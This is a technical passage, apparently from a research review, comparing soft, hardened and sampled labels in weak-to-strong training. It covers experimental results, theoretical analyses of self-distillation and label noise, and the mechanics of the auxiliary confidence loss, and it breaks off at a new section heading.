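When a supervisor writes an answer, the label is usually the text itself. A soft label over whole answers would need a probability for every possible text, which is far too many. A soft label for each token (a word or piece of a word) is possible but large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token answer would need 20 million probabilities.

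Models from different families often split text into different tokens, so the supervisor's probabilities do not line up with the positions at which the student predicts tokens. Cui and colleagues identify this mismatch as the key obstacle to using soft labels for generated text.

The supervisor's text is a hardened label if it was generated at temperature 0, and a sampled label if each token was drawn at random according to its probability. At temperature 0 the supervisor takes the most probable token at each step, but the full answer may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. The supervisor will write an answer that begins with A and has a probability of 0.3, although the answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.4.

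The supervisor still has token probabilities when it writes, and Cui and colleagues pass some of them on to the student. They multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get a probability for the whole word. They then give the student's tokens for the same word probabilities that multiply to that value, with lower probabilities for tokens the student is less confident about. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.6 and the student's confidence is 0.9 on its first token and 0.5 on its second, the two tokens receive about 0.81 and 0.74.

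They tested this on slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as a time or a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. Five supervisors with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters labeled 2,000 requests to train the student, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The score is a form of F1 that runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near matches. The supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680, and the strong ceiling was 0.748. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

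| Target for each token the supervisor wrote | Score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as certain | 0.656 ± 0.016 | −0.15 ± 0.20 |
| Given the supervisor's probability | 0.704 ± 0.025 | 0.45 ± 0.31 |
| The same, with the remaining probability spread over other tokens | 0.721 ± 0.013 | 0.67 ± 0.17 |

This comparison is close to a direct test, and it favors probabilities. The difference in score between the first and second rows is nearly three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing for three runs. Cui and colleagues also report a gain of about 20 points of PGR from the second row to the third, but that difference in score is only about as large as its standard error and could well be noise.

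It is less clear that soft labels caused the improvement. In the third row, the target partly depends on the student's own predictions, which are scaled to fit and used as the probabilities of the other tokens. The second row avoids this for the other tokens. But if they receive no probability, the supervisor's confidence only sets how much each token counts in training and does not limit the student's confidence as an ordinary soft label would.

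The training setup raises further doubts, and the results come from only one dataset. The experiment did not use naive finetuning, since the scores in the third row match those of the full method, which includes the auxiliary confidence loss and replaces ordinary cross-entropy with a Bayesian loss. Cui and colleagues also reused the strong ceiling's training settings instead of tuning them for each kind of label. The student trained on certain labels scored below the average of its supervisors, possibly because those settings suited it badly.

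### Selecting labels by confidence

A supervisor's probabilities can help decide which labels to keep, even if the student never trains on the probabilities themselves. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. They then trained students on only the 5% to 20% of items in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The same pattern held in the language and chess experiments.

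The result suggests that the student would gain little from keeping only the confident half of the items. This is a little surprising, because doing so would raise the accuracy of the labels from 75% to 95% for the calibrated supervisor in the earlier example.

One likely reason is that a cutoff throws away most of the data. Another is that items with confident labels tend to be easy. Burns and colleagues also trained students on correct labels, varying the difficulty of the items while keeping their number fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, so training only on easy items tends to lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Students can also ignore some scattered label errors on their own, which leaves fewer for a cutoff to fix.

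Soft labels use the same information as the cutoff but give uncertain items less weight instead of discarding them. The cutoff's failure at 70% to 80% accuracy shows that acting on calibrated confidence can do more harm than good. It does not show that soft labels fail there too.

More recently, researchers have looked for better signals than the supervisor's probabilities. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had small models answer multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles, then scored each answer for how likely it was to be right. Students trained only on the highest-scoring answers. The labels were plain answers, so the scores only determined which of them the students trained on.

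Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several scores. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is the nearest equivalent of a classifier's confidence. Another is the confidence the supervisor states when asked. Their own method, the trust function, is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal state at the last token of its answer as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, usually from a different dataset than the one they applied it to.

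The table gives the change in student accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the same number of randomly selected weak labels. Each range covers all the students tested.

| Task | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (8 students) | −0.3 to +0.4 | Not reported | +1.0 to +6.2 |
| Mathematics (4 students) | −0.5 to +1.1 | −0.9 to −0.1 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
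| Chess (8 students) | −0.6 to +9.9 | −4.7 to +4.8 | +2.7 to +8.4 |

Log-probability was nearly useless for multiple choice but helped seven of the eight chess students. But when the researchers showed the supervisor five worked examples before computing it, all eight multiple-choice students did better than with random selection, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. These supervisors were pretrained models that had not been finetuned on the task, unlike the well-calibrated supervisors in the original experiments. That may explain why their raw probabilities were so uninformative.

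The trust function shows that a supervisor can contain much more information about its own errors than its probabilities do. One chess supervisor solved only 6.9% of test puzzles, but 95% of the labels in its selected set were correct. Unlike the log-probability, the trust function requires a set of questions with known answers.

These gains do not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that a cutoff rarely helps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, so their results show that a good selection beats a random one of equal size, but not that it beats training on all the labels. Their supervisors were also very weak, with accuracies between about 4% and 53% in most cases, and Burns and colleagues found that a cutoff helps when labels are poor.

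The trust function also favored easy puzzles. To test how much this mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues picked puzzles that were just as easy but whose labels were no more accurate than those of randomly selected puzzles. Compared with random selection, students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 2.7 points higher, while students with 8 and 14 billion scored 1.0 and 2.2 points lower. For the larger students, more accurate labels therefore have to offset the harm from selecting easy puzzles.

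A score like this could also be used to weight each label in the loss, which would be closer to using soft labels than filtering is. Uzunoğlu and colleagues mention weighting but tested only filtering. For a yes-or-no item, a score of 0.7 for "yes" could serve directly as a soft label, but the same score for a written answer could not, because it doesn't specify which other answers should share the remaining 0.3.

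### What a controlled test would need

None of these results settles whether soft or hardened labels are better for naive finetuning on yes-or-no items, the setting of most of the original experiments. A simple test would have one supervisor label a set of items once, then train identical copies of a student on those items in the same order with ordinary cross-entropy, one copy on the soft labels and the other on the hardened labels. Training a third copy on sampled labels would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of a different target.

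Each label type needs its own learning rate. Hardened labels produce larger gradients than soft labels when the student is undecided, so a rate that suits them may be too low for soft labels. The Adam optimizer, the default in the released code, rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. This removes only part of the difference, because the gradients also change differently during training. Researchers could use the correct answers to choose the rates on a few datasets set aside for tuning.

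A stopping rule based on agreement with the supervisor's verdicts might also favor one label type, since hardened labels train the student toward those verdicts. It would be safer to save each student at regular intervals and report its accuracy at the stopping point chosen using the weak labels, at the end of training, and at its best checkpoint. A label type that wins only at the best checkpoint would be of little use to someone without correct answers, who couldn't tell which checkpoint that was.

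The test would also have to be large. With 1,000 test items and an accuracy of 80%, each measurement has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone, although scoring both students on the same items reduces the noise in the comparison. Variation between training runs adds more noise. In one of the single-supervisor slot-filling experiments by Cui and colleagues, PGR averaged −0.07 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.72. Running both label types on 22 datasets with five learning rates and five random seeds would take 1,100 short training runs, which is feasible for small models.

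For each dataset, researchers should also report how accurate the supervisor is at each level of confidence. Soft labels should do best where the supervisor's more confident labels are more often right, and hardened labels should do best where its confidence is misleading. An average over all datasets could hide both effects.

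## When theory favors soft labels, hardened labels or neither

A mathematical model can vary the form of the labels while holding everything else fixed, a control that the experiments lack. However, most of the theorems concern linear classifiers on fixed features, which are simpler than language models. The theorems apply approximately to language models when finetuning changes the weights only slightly. The model's output then changes almost linearly with the weights, so finetuning behaves like training a linear classifier on features fixed by pretraining. This description is exact for a linear probe but rough at best for full finetuning, where it becomes less accurate the further the weights move.

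### When the choice changes only constants

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai describe each item by a long list of random Gaussian features. The correct answer is "yes" whenever one of these features is positive, but neither model is given the identity of that feature. It belongs to a small group of features that vary more than the rest, and this group stands out more clearly in the strong model's features than in the weak model's.

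The supervisor trains on a small set of correct labels, and the student trains on a much larger set of the supervisor's hardened labels. Both have more features than training items, and both use the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. Keeping the weights small favors the features that vary most, because a small weight on such a feature has a large effect on the output.

The supervisor's labels depend slightly on the decisive feature and mostly on irrelevant ones. Wu and Sahai track how much of the decisive feature remains in the student's output, which they call survival, and how much irrelevant variation comes along with it, which they call contamination. Only the ratio of the two matters for accuracy:

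accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(survival / contamination)

Ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10 give accuracies of 53%, 75% and 97%. Wu and Sahai prove that as the datasets grow, the supervisor's ratio can shrink toward zero while the student's grows without limit, so the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance and the student's approaches 100%. If the number of weak labels grows more slowly than a certain rate, the student's accuracy also approaches chance.

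Wu and Sahai remark that the student could train on the supervisor's real-valued scores instead of hardened labels, and that this would affect only constants. A constant factor doesn't change whether the ratio grows without limit, so the student succeeds or fails under the same conditions with either kind of label.

In an experiment of fixed size, however, a constant factor can matter a great deal. If soft labels doubled the ratio from 1 to 2, accuracy would rise from 75% to 85%, but the theorem's conclusion would be the same. The remark is therefore good evidence that hardening doesn't destroy weak-to-strong generalization on yes-or-no items, but it is no evidence that the two label types perform equally well on a real dataset. Even in Wu and Sahai's simulations, which started from 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels.

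When there are many classes, labels that name a single class give the student few positive examples of each. With 100 equally common classes, each class is the label for only 1 item in 100. Wu and Sahai argue that if the supervisor instead gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on every class for each item, the student can succeed in some settings where it would fail with the same number of *correct* single-class labels. The supervisor's verdicts are less accurate, but the student learns something about every class from each item.

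They liken this to using soft labels in distillation, but the likeness is only partial because each of the 100 verdicts is itself hardened. The gain comes from information about all the classes, not from the supervisor's confidence. On a yes-or-no item, the verdict on one class already determines the verdict on the other, so the advantage disappears.

### Hardened labels can remove random errors

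Much of the remaining theory concerns a model that learns from its own predictions or from those of an identical model. This is called self-distillation when the predictions are soft. Researchers usually assume that correct labels were corrupted at random and study whether a second round of training can undo the corruption.

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) studies hardened predictions. The items form two classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly, with a gap between them. Each training label is flipped independently with a probability p below one half. The classifier's weights are the sum of the feature vectors of the items labeled "yes" minus the sum for those labeled "no". The classifier then relabels the training items with its own yes-or-no predictions and recalculates its weights.

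Retraining helps if the new labels are more accurate than the old ones, which depends on the gap between the classes. The first classifier correctly labels an item far from the boundary even if that item's original label was flipped, because the other items outweigh it, but it may mislabel a flipped item close to the boundary. In an example with widely separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same number of items and the same amount of noise but a small gap, retraining didn't improve accuracy, because the first classifier had corrected few of the flipped labels.

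The theorem makes this precise for labels that are close to random. If p is the fraction of labels flipped, the first classifier's error falls exponentially at a rate that depends on (1 − 2p)², while the error after retraining falls at a rate that depends on 1 − 2p. With 45% of labels flipped, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, which is why retraining helps most when the noise is heaviest. The number of items must also lie in a certain range, which for 100 features and 45% noise runs from about 10,000 to 1 million, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Below that range, the first classifier's predictions are not reliably better than the labels it trained on.

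The gains are smaller on real images. Das and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with labels randomized to protect privacy. At the highest noise level, only 33% of the given labels were correct, but 59% of the trained network's predictions on the same images were. Retraining on all the predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on images where the prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%, even though this left just 31% of the images.

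The theorem compares retraining with the first round of training, so it doesn't show that hardened labels are better than soft ones. In this setting, hardening also has a purpose unrelated to weak supervisors. If a model retrains on its own probabilities, with the same items and plain cross-entropy, the loss is already at its minimum, so training doesn't change the model. Thresholding the probabilities gives it something new to learn. A strong student whose features differ from its supervisor's can learn a lot from either kind of label.

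Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, compare soft and hardened labels directly. Their classes are overlapping clouds of points, so no classifier can be perfect, and they flip a fraction of the labels at random. They train a linear classifier on these labels, then train a second one on the first one's predictions, either soft or hardened. They choose the regularization (the penalty on large weights) and the temperature of the soft labels to minimize error on new data.

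With a perfectly tuned temperature, soft labels do at least as well as hardened ones, because the temperature can be lowered toward zero, which hardens the labels, whenever that works best. Hardening reduces performance very little, though. With noisy labels and plenty of data, where self-distillation helped most, hardened labels were nearly as effective as soft ones. Soft labels had a clear advantage when there was little noise or little data, but the total improvement in those conditions was small. With no noise, error fell by less than 0.4 percentage points in a closely related model.

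Takanami and colleagues checked the pattern by training a linear classifier on a pretrained network's features to tell cats from dogs, with 40% of the labels flipped. Self-distillation improved performance by about 5% at medium dataset sizes. Hardened labels provided much of the benefit, and the relative advantage of soft labels grew as the dataset got smaller.

The theoretical curves come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agree well with simulations. They also assume perfect tuning, which is a more serious limitation for weak-to-strong training because such tuning requires correct labels. At a badly chosen temperature, soft labels might easily do worse than hardened ones.

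### Soft labels can reveal which labels are wrong

Hardening is harmful when a teacher's predicted labels repeat the errors in its training labels but its confidence indicates which ones are wrong. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) analyzes this effect for two classes. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) extends the analysis to many classes and derives a formula that explains it.

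Their model keeps the features fixed and trains only a regularized linear classifier. They assume that any two items from the same class are equally similar and that items from different classes are less similar. They also replace the function that turns scores into probabilities with a straight-line approximation. Under these assumptions, the prediction for a training item after t rounds of training is

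p^t × (its given label) + (q^t − p^t) × (average given label in its true class) + (1 − q^t) × (an even split over all classes)

The teacher is round 1, and the first student trained on its soft labels is round 2. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, with p smaller than q, and depend on the regularization and on how similar the items are. Each round reduces the influence of an item's own label relative to the average label of its class. The item's own label may be wrong, but the average points to the right answer as long as correct labels are the most common.

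The table shows what hardening would do in a small example with two classes, 30% of labels flipped, p = 1/3 and q = 1. It gives the probability assigned to the right answer.

| Model | Correctly labeled item | Mislabeled item |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Student trained on the teacher's soft labels | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Student trained on the teacher's hardened labels | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The teacher's predictions for the mislabeled items all fall on the wrong side of 0.5, but only narrowly. Its soft labels preserve these narrow margins, and a student trained on them moves the predictions across 0.5 and answers every item correctly. Hardening the teacher's predictions reproduces exactly the labels it was trained on, including the flipped ones. A student with the same features and regularization is then identical to the teacher, and further rounds would change nothing.

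In this example, the teacher can correct the flips when they affect fewer than 25% of labels, and the first student can correct them up to about 44%. Repeating the process raises the limit further, but not indefinitely in practice, because if q is even slightly below 1, each round moves the predictions closer to an even split until they carry no information.

Jeong and Chung found smaller gains on CIFAR-100. They trained linear classifiers on a pretrained network's features after corrupting most of the labels. With 85% of the labels wrong, the teacher reached 35.3% accuracy and the best of three successive students reached 38.4%.

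They also tried a label between soft and hardened, which gives a probability of one half to each of the teacher's two most likely classes and zero to the rest. This did better still, at 42.2%. In their model, it works perfectly whenever the correct label is the most common one in every class, because the right answer is always among the top two. But with 70% of the labels wrong, ordinary soft labels did slightly better. The method is useless on yes-or-no items because every label would be an even split.

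The model has limited implications for weak supervisors. Its teacher is less confident on mislabeled items because it trained on those items, and their flipped labels conflicted with the rest of the class. A weak supervisor labels items it has never seen, so lower confidence on its mistakes must have another source. Calibration can be that source, as the well-calibrated supervisors in the original experiments suggest, but the theorem does not guarantee that a weak supervisor will be less confident when it is wrong.

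Assuming that all items of a class are equally similar also implies that the supervisor's errors are spread evenly among them. When the errors follow a pattern, the labels of the most similar items can be wrong in the same way, and averaging them reinforces the error.

### Soft labels make the supervisor easier to copy

Soft labels also have advantages when the teacher makes no errors. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, ask how large a student has to be. The student is a network with one hidden layer, and the teacher is an idealized network of infinite width that classifies every training item correctly. The teacher's hardened labels are therefore the correct labels, so comparing them with its soft labels isolates the effect of the probabilities.

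The answer depends on the margin γ, which measures how clearly the ideal network can separate the classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough to bring the average classification error during training below ε with soft labels, and about 1/γ⁴ are enough with hardened labels. For a margin of 0.01 and an error of 5%, that is 200,000 neurons with soft labels and 100 million with hardened labels. However, the proof doesn't show that a smaller network would fail on hardened labels.

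The difference arises because soft labels are easier for the student to fit. In this model the teacher's logits never exceed 1 in absolute value, so its labels stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and the student can match them with small changes to its starting weights. Training on hardened labels keeps making the logits larger in absolute value, and the analysis has to allow larger weight changes the smaller the margin is.

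Mandal and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4. Networks with four hidden neurons reached 88.8% accuracy when trained on ordinary labels and 95.6% when trained on a larger network's soft labels. With eight neurons, accuracy was 95.8% and 96.6%. The benefit was largest for the smallest student, so the result is a poor guide to weak-to-strong training, where the student is the larger model. The smaller weight changes may still be relevant because they could help a pretrained model keep more of what it learned in pretraining, but the theorem does not cover pretraining.

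The number of training items can matter as much as the size of the network. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the probability of "yes" follows a logistic formula that uses only s of the d available features. If there are more items than features and no feature is redundant, a learner can recover the formula exactly from the true probabilities, but not from labels sampled from them.

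The harm from sampled labels depends on the training algorithm. Many standard methods, such as gradient descent on an ordinary linear classifier, are rotation invariant. If the feature space is rotated, their predictions rotate with it, so they cannot favor individual features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that with sampled labels, the loss of any such method exceeds the best possible loss by an amount of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of items. A method that writes each weight as a product of two numbers, which favors solutions with few active features, reduces the excess to order s × log(d)/n, where s is the number of features that matter. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter and 100,000 items, the excess is about 0.0003 instead of 0.01, before constants.

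This is a strong result against sampled labels, but it has little bearing on hardened ones. In this model, thresholding the probabilities would always label an item with the correct side of the boundary.

The efficiency of soft labels can also be a disadvantage when the teacher is weak. Ghosh and colleagues model a student that recovers the formula that produced its labels, and they assume this formula is the truth. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's formula produces the labels. If the student's features can express the supervisor's scores exactly and there are more items than features, the soft labels determine that formula completely, and the student inherits all the supervisor's errors. Hardened labels would slow this copying.

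The exact version of this problem is unlikely in practice, because a large language model has far more parameters than a finetuning set has items, and its features rarely reproduce another network's scores perfectly. The exact version is more plausible for linear probes, which often train on more items than they have features.

### Combining the supervisor's answer with the student's

Instead of choosing a better label, one can train the student on whatever labels are available and combine its predictions with the supervisor's afterwards. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, study the combination

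(1 − ξ) × teacher's prediction + ξ × student's prediction

where the student has trained only on the teacher's predictions for new, unlabeled items. The mixing weight ξ can be any number, including a negative one or one above 1. (The auxiliary confidence loss mixes predictions too, but inside the training target.)

For numerical predictions, three averages determine the best weight. Let R be the teacher's mean squared error, S the student's, and C the average product of their errors on the same item. The squared error of the combination is R − 2ξ(R − C) + ξ²(R + S − 2C), which is smallest at

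ξ = (R − C) / (R + S − 2C)

Suppose R is 1, S is 1.1 and C is 0.9. The student is worse than the teacher, but the best weight on the student is 1/3, and the combined error is 0.97, lower than either error alone. If S is 1.3 and C is 1.1, the best weight is −1 and the combined error is 0.9. The negative weight moves the combination away from the student, which helps because the student exaggerates the teacher's mistakes.

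The formula guarantees an improvement over the teacher unless R equals C. Dang and colleagues prove that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the best combination beats the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the only exception is a teacher whose penalty was already ideal.

Their result for classification applies directly to hardened labels. The teacher gives only a class label, which is wrong on the same fraction of items in each class, and the student is a regularized logistic classifier on fixed features. Items of the same class are equally similar, as in Jeong and Chung's model, but here items of different classes have zero similarity. When the teacher's error rate is just below 50%, the student repeats all of the teacher's mistakes. Even then, some mixing weight gives perfect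 accuracy in the limit of unlimited data.

The earlier example with 30% of labels wrong shows how. The student gives the right answer a probability of about 0.47 on the items its teacher got wrong and 0.80 on the others, while the teacher's verdict gives it 0 on the first kind of item and 1 on the second. With a mixing weight of 1.5, the combined value is 1.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.70 for the first kind and 1.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 for the second, so it favors the right answer on both. Subtracting part of the teacher's verdict cancels the influence that each item's own label had on the student and leaves the average over its class. Any weight between about 1.07 and 2.5 would work here.

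Hardening the labels therefore does not necessarily destroy the information a student needs. In this model, the student's probabilities contain it even when its predicted labels do not, but using it requires finding the right weight.

Dang and colleagues prove that unlabeled data cannot determine the best weight to put on the student's predictions relative to the teacher's. Their argument compares two worlds with the same items, teacher and student. In one, the correct answers equal the teacher's predictions plus random noise, so the best weight is 0, and in the other they equal the student's predictions plus noise, so the best weight is 1. Everything observable without correct answers is identical in both worlds, so any rule for choosing the weight from unlabeled data must give the same result in both and be wrong in at least one, however much data and computing power are available.

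The problem is even more extreme in classification. If all the correct answers were reversed, a teacher that is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no items would be wrong on 70%, but the unlabeled data would stay the same. A mixing weight that gives perfect accuracy in one case therefore gives zero accuracy in the other.

A small set of correctly labeled items that neither model trained on is enough to solve this. R, S and C are averages, so they can be estimated from the two finished models' errors on these items. As the set grows, the estimated weight converges to the best one regardless of the number of features, because the procedure fits only one number and retrains neither model.

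Experiments by Dang and colleagues suggest that the weight can vary widely. They trained linear classifiers for CIFAR-100 on a pretrained network's features, with 20% of the labels corrupted, and used soft labels for the student. With weak regularization, the teacher scored 52.9%, the student 53.8% and the combination 54.9%, at a weight of 4.1. With stronger regularization, the teacher scored 57.7%, the student only 47.3% and the combination 59.0%, at a weight of −17.8. No default weight would have worked in both cases. The combination also requires the supervisor to stay available after training, which would be costly if the supervisor were a person.

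### Which conditions matter for language models

The type of error the weak model makes probably matters most to which labels theory favors. Most of the results that favor soft labels assume either a correct teacher or labels corrupted at random, and a weak model fits neither assumption. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such a model is a fixed function. It always gives the same wrong answer to the same item, so its labels are not corrupted at random.

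Their own theory relies on a condition on neighboring items instead of randomness. A student can correct a mistake if the mislabeled item has many correctly labeled neighbors and the student tends to treat neighbors alike, because repeating the mistake would mean getting the neighbors wrong too. Their example is a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, but a linear classifier on a pretrained model's sentence features does better than the rule because it groups reviews by meaning.

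Lang and colleagues use plain class labels, which confirms that correction does not need probabilities. Whether probabilities would help further depends on how well the supervisor's confidence tracks its errors.

How much of the supervisor a student can copy depends on the features they share. The self-distillation results assume identical features. Under that assumption, hardening is the only source of change in unregularized retraining, while in Jeong and Chung's model it restores the original errors. A strong student has richer features than its supervisor, so neither extreme applies. The artificial supervisors that Burns and colleagues built from the student's own features come closest to the case where soft labels would be harmful. Students barely improved even when trained on those supervisors' hardened labels, and exact probabilities would probably have made the supervisors even easier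 to copy.

The theory gives little reason to expect a large difference between soft and hardened labels when there are only two classes, as in most weak-to-strong experiments on language models. It gives more reason to expect one for generated text, because each token is a choice among many thousands of classes and a single written token leaves out the other tokens the supervisor considered plausible. The slot-filling results of Cui and colleagues are consistent with this, though their experiment could not isolate the cause.

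How much hardening can hurt depends on how well the strong model's features separate right answers from wrong ones. If they already separate them well, as they may for sentiment or simple factual questions, either type of label should work as long as the supervisor is right on most items in each group of similar ones. Where the classes overlap, fewer of the supervisor's errors are corrected, and its confidence has more influence on the result. The classes may well overlap in preference data for reward models, since two responses often differ only slightly in quality. A controlled comparison of label types would therefore be more informative there than on the easier language tasks.

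## How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Burns and colleagues designed the auxiliary confidence loss to keep the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. The loss includes the student's own answer in the training target.

### Two ways to write the loss

Let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and q the student's. Let h be the student's prediction after hardening, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. For one item, the loss is

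L = (1 − α) × CE(w, q) + α × CE(h, q)

The first term is the naive finetuning loss with a reduced weight. The second treats the student's current answer as the correct label, so it shrinks as the student becomes more confident, even on items where the student and supervisor disagree.

Cross-entropy is linear in its label, so the two terms combine into a single cross-entropy against a mixed target:

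L = CE(y, q), where y = (1 − α)w + αh

The two forms train the student identically. The second is easier to reason about because the student's logit still moves in proportion to y − q, and only y has changed. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the loss with the same hardened self-prediction.

Suppose the threshold for hardening is 0.5, the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Then h is 1, and the mixing weight determines the target:

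| Mixing weight α | Target with the soft weak label 0.3 | Push on the student | Target if the weak label is hardened to 0 | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.29 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.025 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

With the soft label and α at 0.5, the student still loses confidence, but the target is 0.65, so its answer remains "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is above the student's 0.8, so the student becomes slightly more confident even though its supervisor disagrees.

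In the earlier example, the student gives 0.95 to the right answer on 100 items, while its supervisor is right on 70 and always gives 0.7 to its favored answer. If the student fits its targets completely, naive finetuning moves its probability for the right answer to 0.7 on those 70 items and 0.3 on the other 30, so it copies every error. With the confidence loss at α = 0.5, the probabilities move to 0.85 and 0.65 instead. The student becomes less confident on every item but still gets all 100 right.

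The loss preserves wrong answers in the same way. If the student assigns the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the supervisor assigns it 0.9, the target at α = 0.5 is 0.45, and the student stays wrong. The loss should therefore help only if the student is right more often than the supervisor on the items where they disagree.

### When a weak label can still change the answer

If the student answers "yes", the target stays above 0.5 when (1 − α)w + α > 0.5, which rearranges to

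w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

For a student that answers "no", the target stays on the "no" side when w < 0.5/(1 − α). At α = 0.3, the cutoff for a student that answers "yes" is 0.286, so any soft label above that value keeps the target on the "yes" side, while a hardened label of 0 moves it to 0.3. At α = 0.5 this cutoff reaches zero, and a hardened label that disagrees with the student brings the target to exactly 0.5. Above α = 0.5, no weak label can move the target to the side opposite the student's answer.

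Measuring everything from 0.5 shows how the two models share the decision:

y − 0.5 = (1 − α)(w − 0.5) ± α/2

The student's contribution is α/2 if it answers "yes" and −α/2 if it answers "no", however confident it is. The supervisor's contribution depends on its confidence if the weak label is soft, but always has size (1 − α)/2 if the label is hardened.

With soft weak labels and hardened self-predictions, the targets therefore switch gradually from the supervisor's answers to the student's as α rises. Suppose the student answers "yes" on several items and the supervisor leans "no" on all of them. The target switches to "yes" at α = 0.09 where the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0.45, at 0.29 where it gave 0.3, and at 0.44 where it gave 0.1. If the supervisor's confidence is informative, the first targets to switch are those on the items it is most likely to have wrong. With hardened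 weak labels, the target matches the supervisor's answer on every disagreement until α reaches 0.5, and the student's after that. Soft labels from a very overconfident supervisor behave almost the same way as hardened ones.

Once α is above 0.5, the supervisor's confidence affects only how confident the student can become, not which side of 0.5 the target is on. At α = 0.75, if the student answers "yes", the target is 0.75 when w is 0 and 1 when w is 1.

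Weak labels can still change an answer through other items. Suppose α is 0.5 and a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on one item, where the weak label is 0.2. The target is 0.6, so training on this item pushes the probability up, in proportion to the gap of 0.05. On a similar item, the student's probability is 0.95 and the weak label is 0.1. The target there is 0.55, so the push is downward and the gap is 0.40. If the two items share enough features, the second item's larger push can move the first item's probability below 0.5. The first item's hardened prediction then flips to "no", its target drops from 0.6 to 0.1, and training reinforces the new answer.

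### Why the student's prediction is hardened

The effect of using the student's probability q in place of h depends on how the training code treats q. If the code treats q as a fixed target, the second term has zero gradient, because the prediction already matches its target. The gradient of the whole loss is then (1 − α)(q − w), which is the naive gradient multiplied by a constant. The student still moves toward w, but more slowly, and an optimizer such as Adam would cancel most of the slowdown.

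If the code lets gradients flow through both copies of q, the second term becomes CE(q, q), which is the entropy of the student's prediction. Entropy is highest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1, so minimizing it makes the student more confident. EleutherAI tested this version as a separate loss. Gradient descent on this loss moves the logit z in proportion to z × q(1 − q).

Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy penalty and a squared penalty, −(q − 0.5)². Both fall as the student's prediction q moves away from 0.5. The entropy formula in their paper has the opposite sign, so minimizing it would reward uncertainty, but they state the aim clearly. The table shows how strongly each version pushes a student toward "yes" when "yes" is already its more likely answer, before multiplying by α.

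| Student's probability of "yes" | Hardened prediction | Soft prediction as a fixed target | Entropy penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The hardened prediction has its strongest effect when the student is almost undecided. The two penalties have little effect there and are strongest at a probability of about 0.8.

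This matters in practice when the student and supervisor disagree. If the mixing weight is 0.5 or less and an item is trained alone for long enough, an entropy penalty cannot keep the student's answer on the opposite side of 0.5 from the weak label. In the worked example, a student that starts at 0.8 with a weak label of 0.3 falls to about 0.10. The penalty slows this fall at first, but once the student's answer has changed to "no", it makes the student more confident in that answer than the supervisor was. With the hardened prediction, the student stops at 0.65, so its answer stays "yes".

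Hardening gives a student prediction of 0.51 the same target as one of 0.99, so training may make the student confident in an answer that was close to a guess.

### A threshold that depends on the batch

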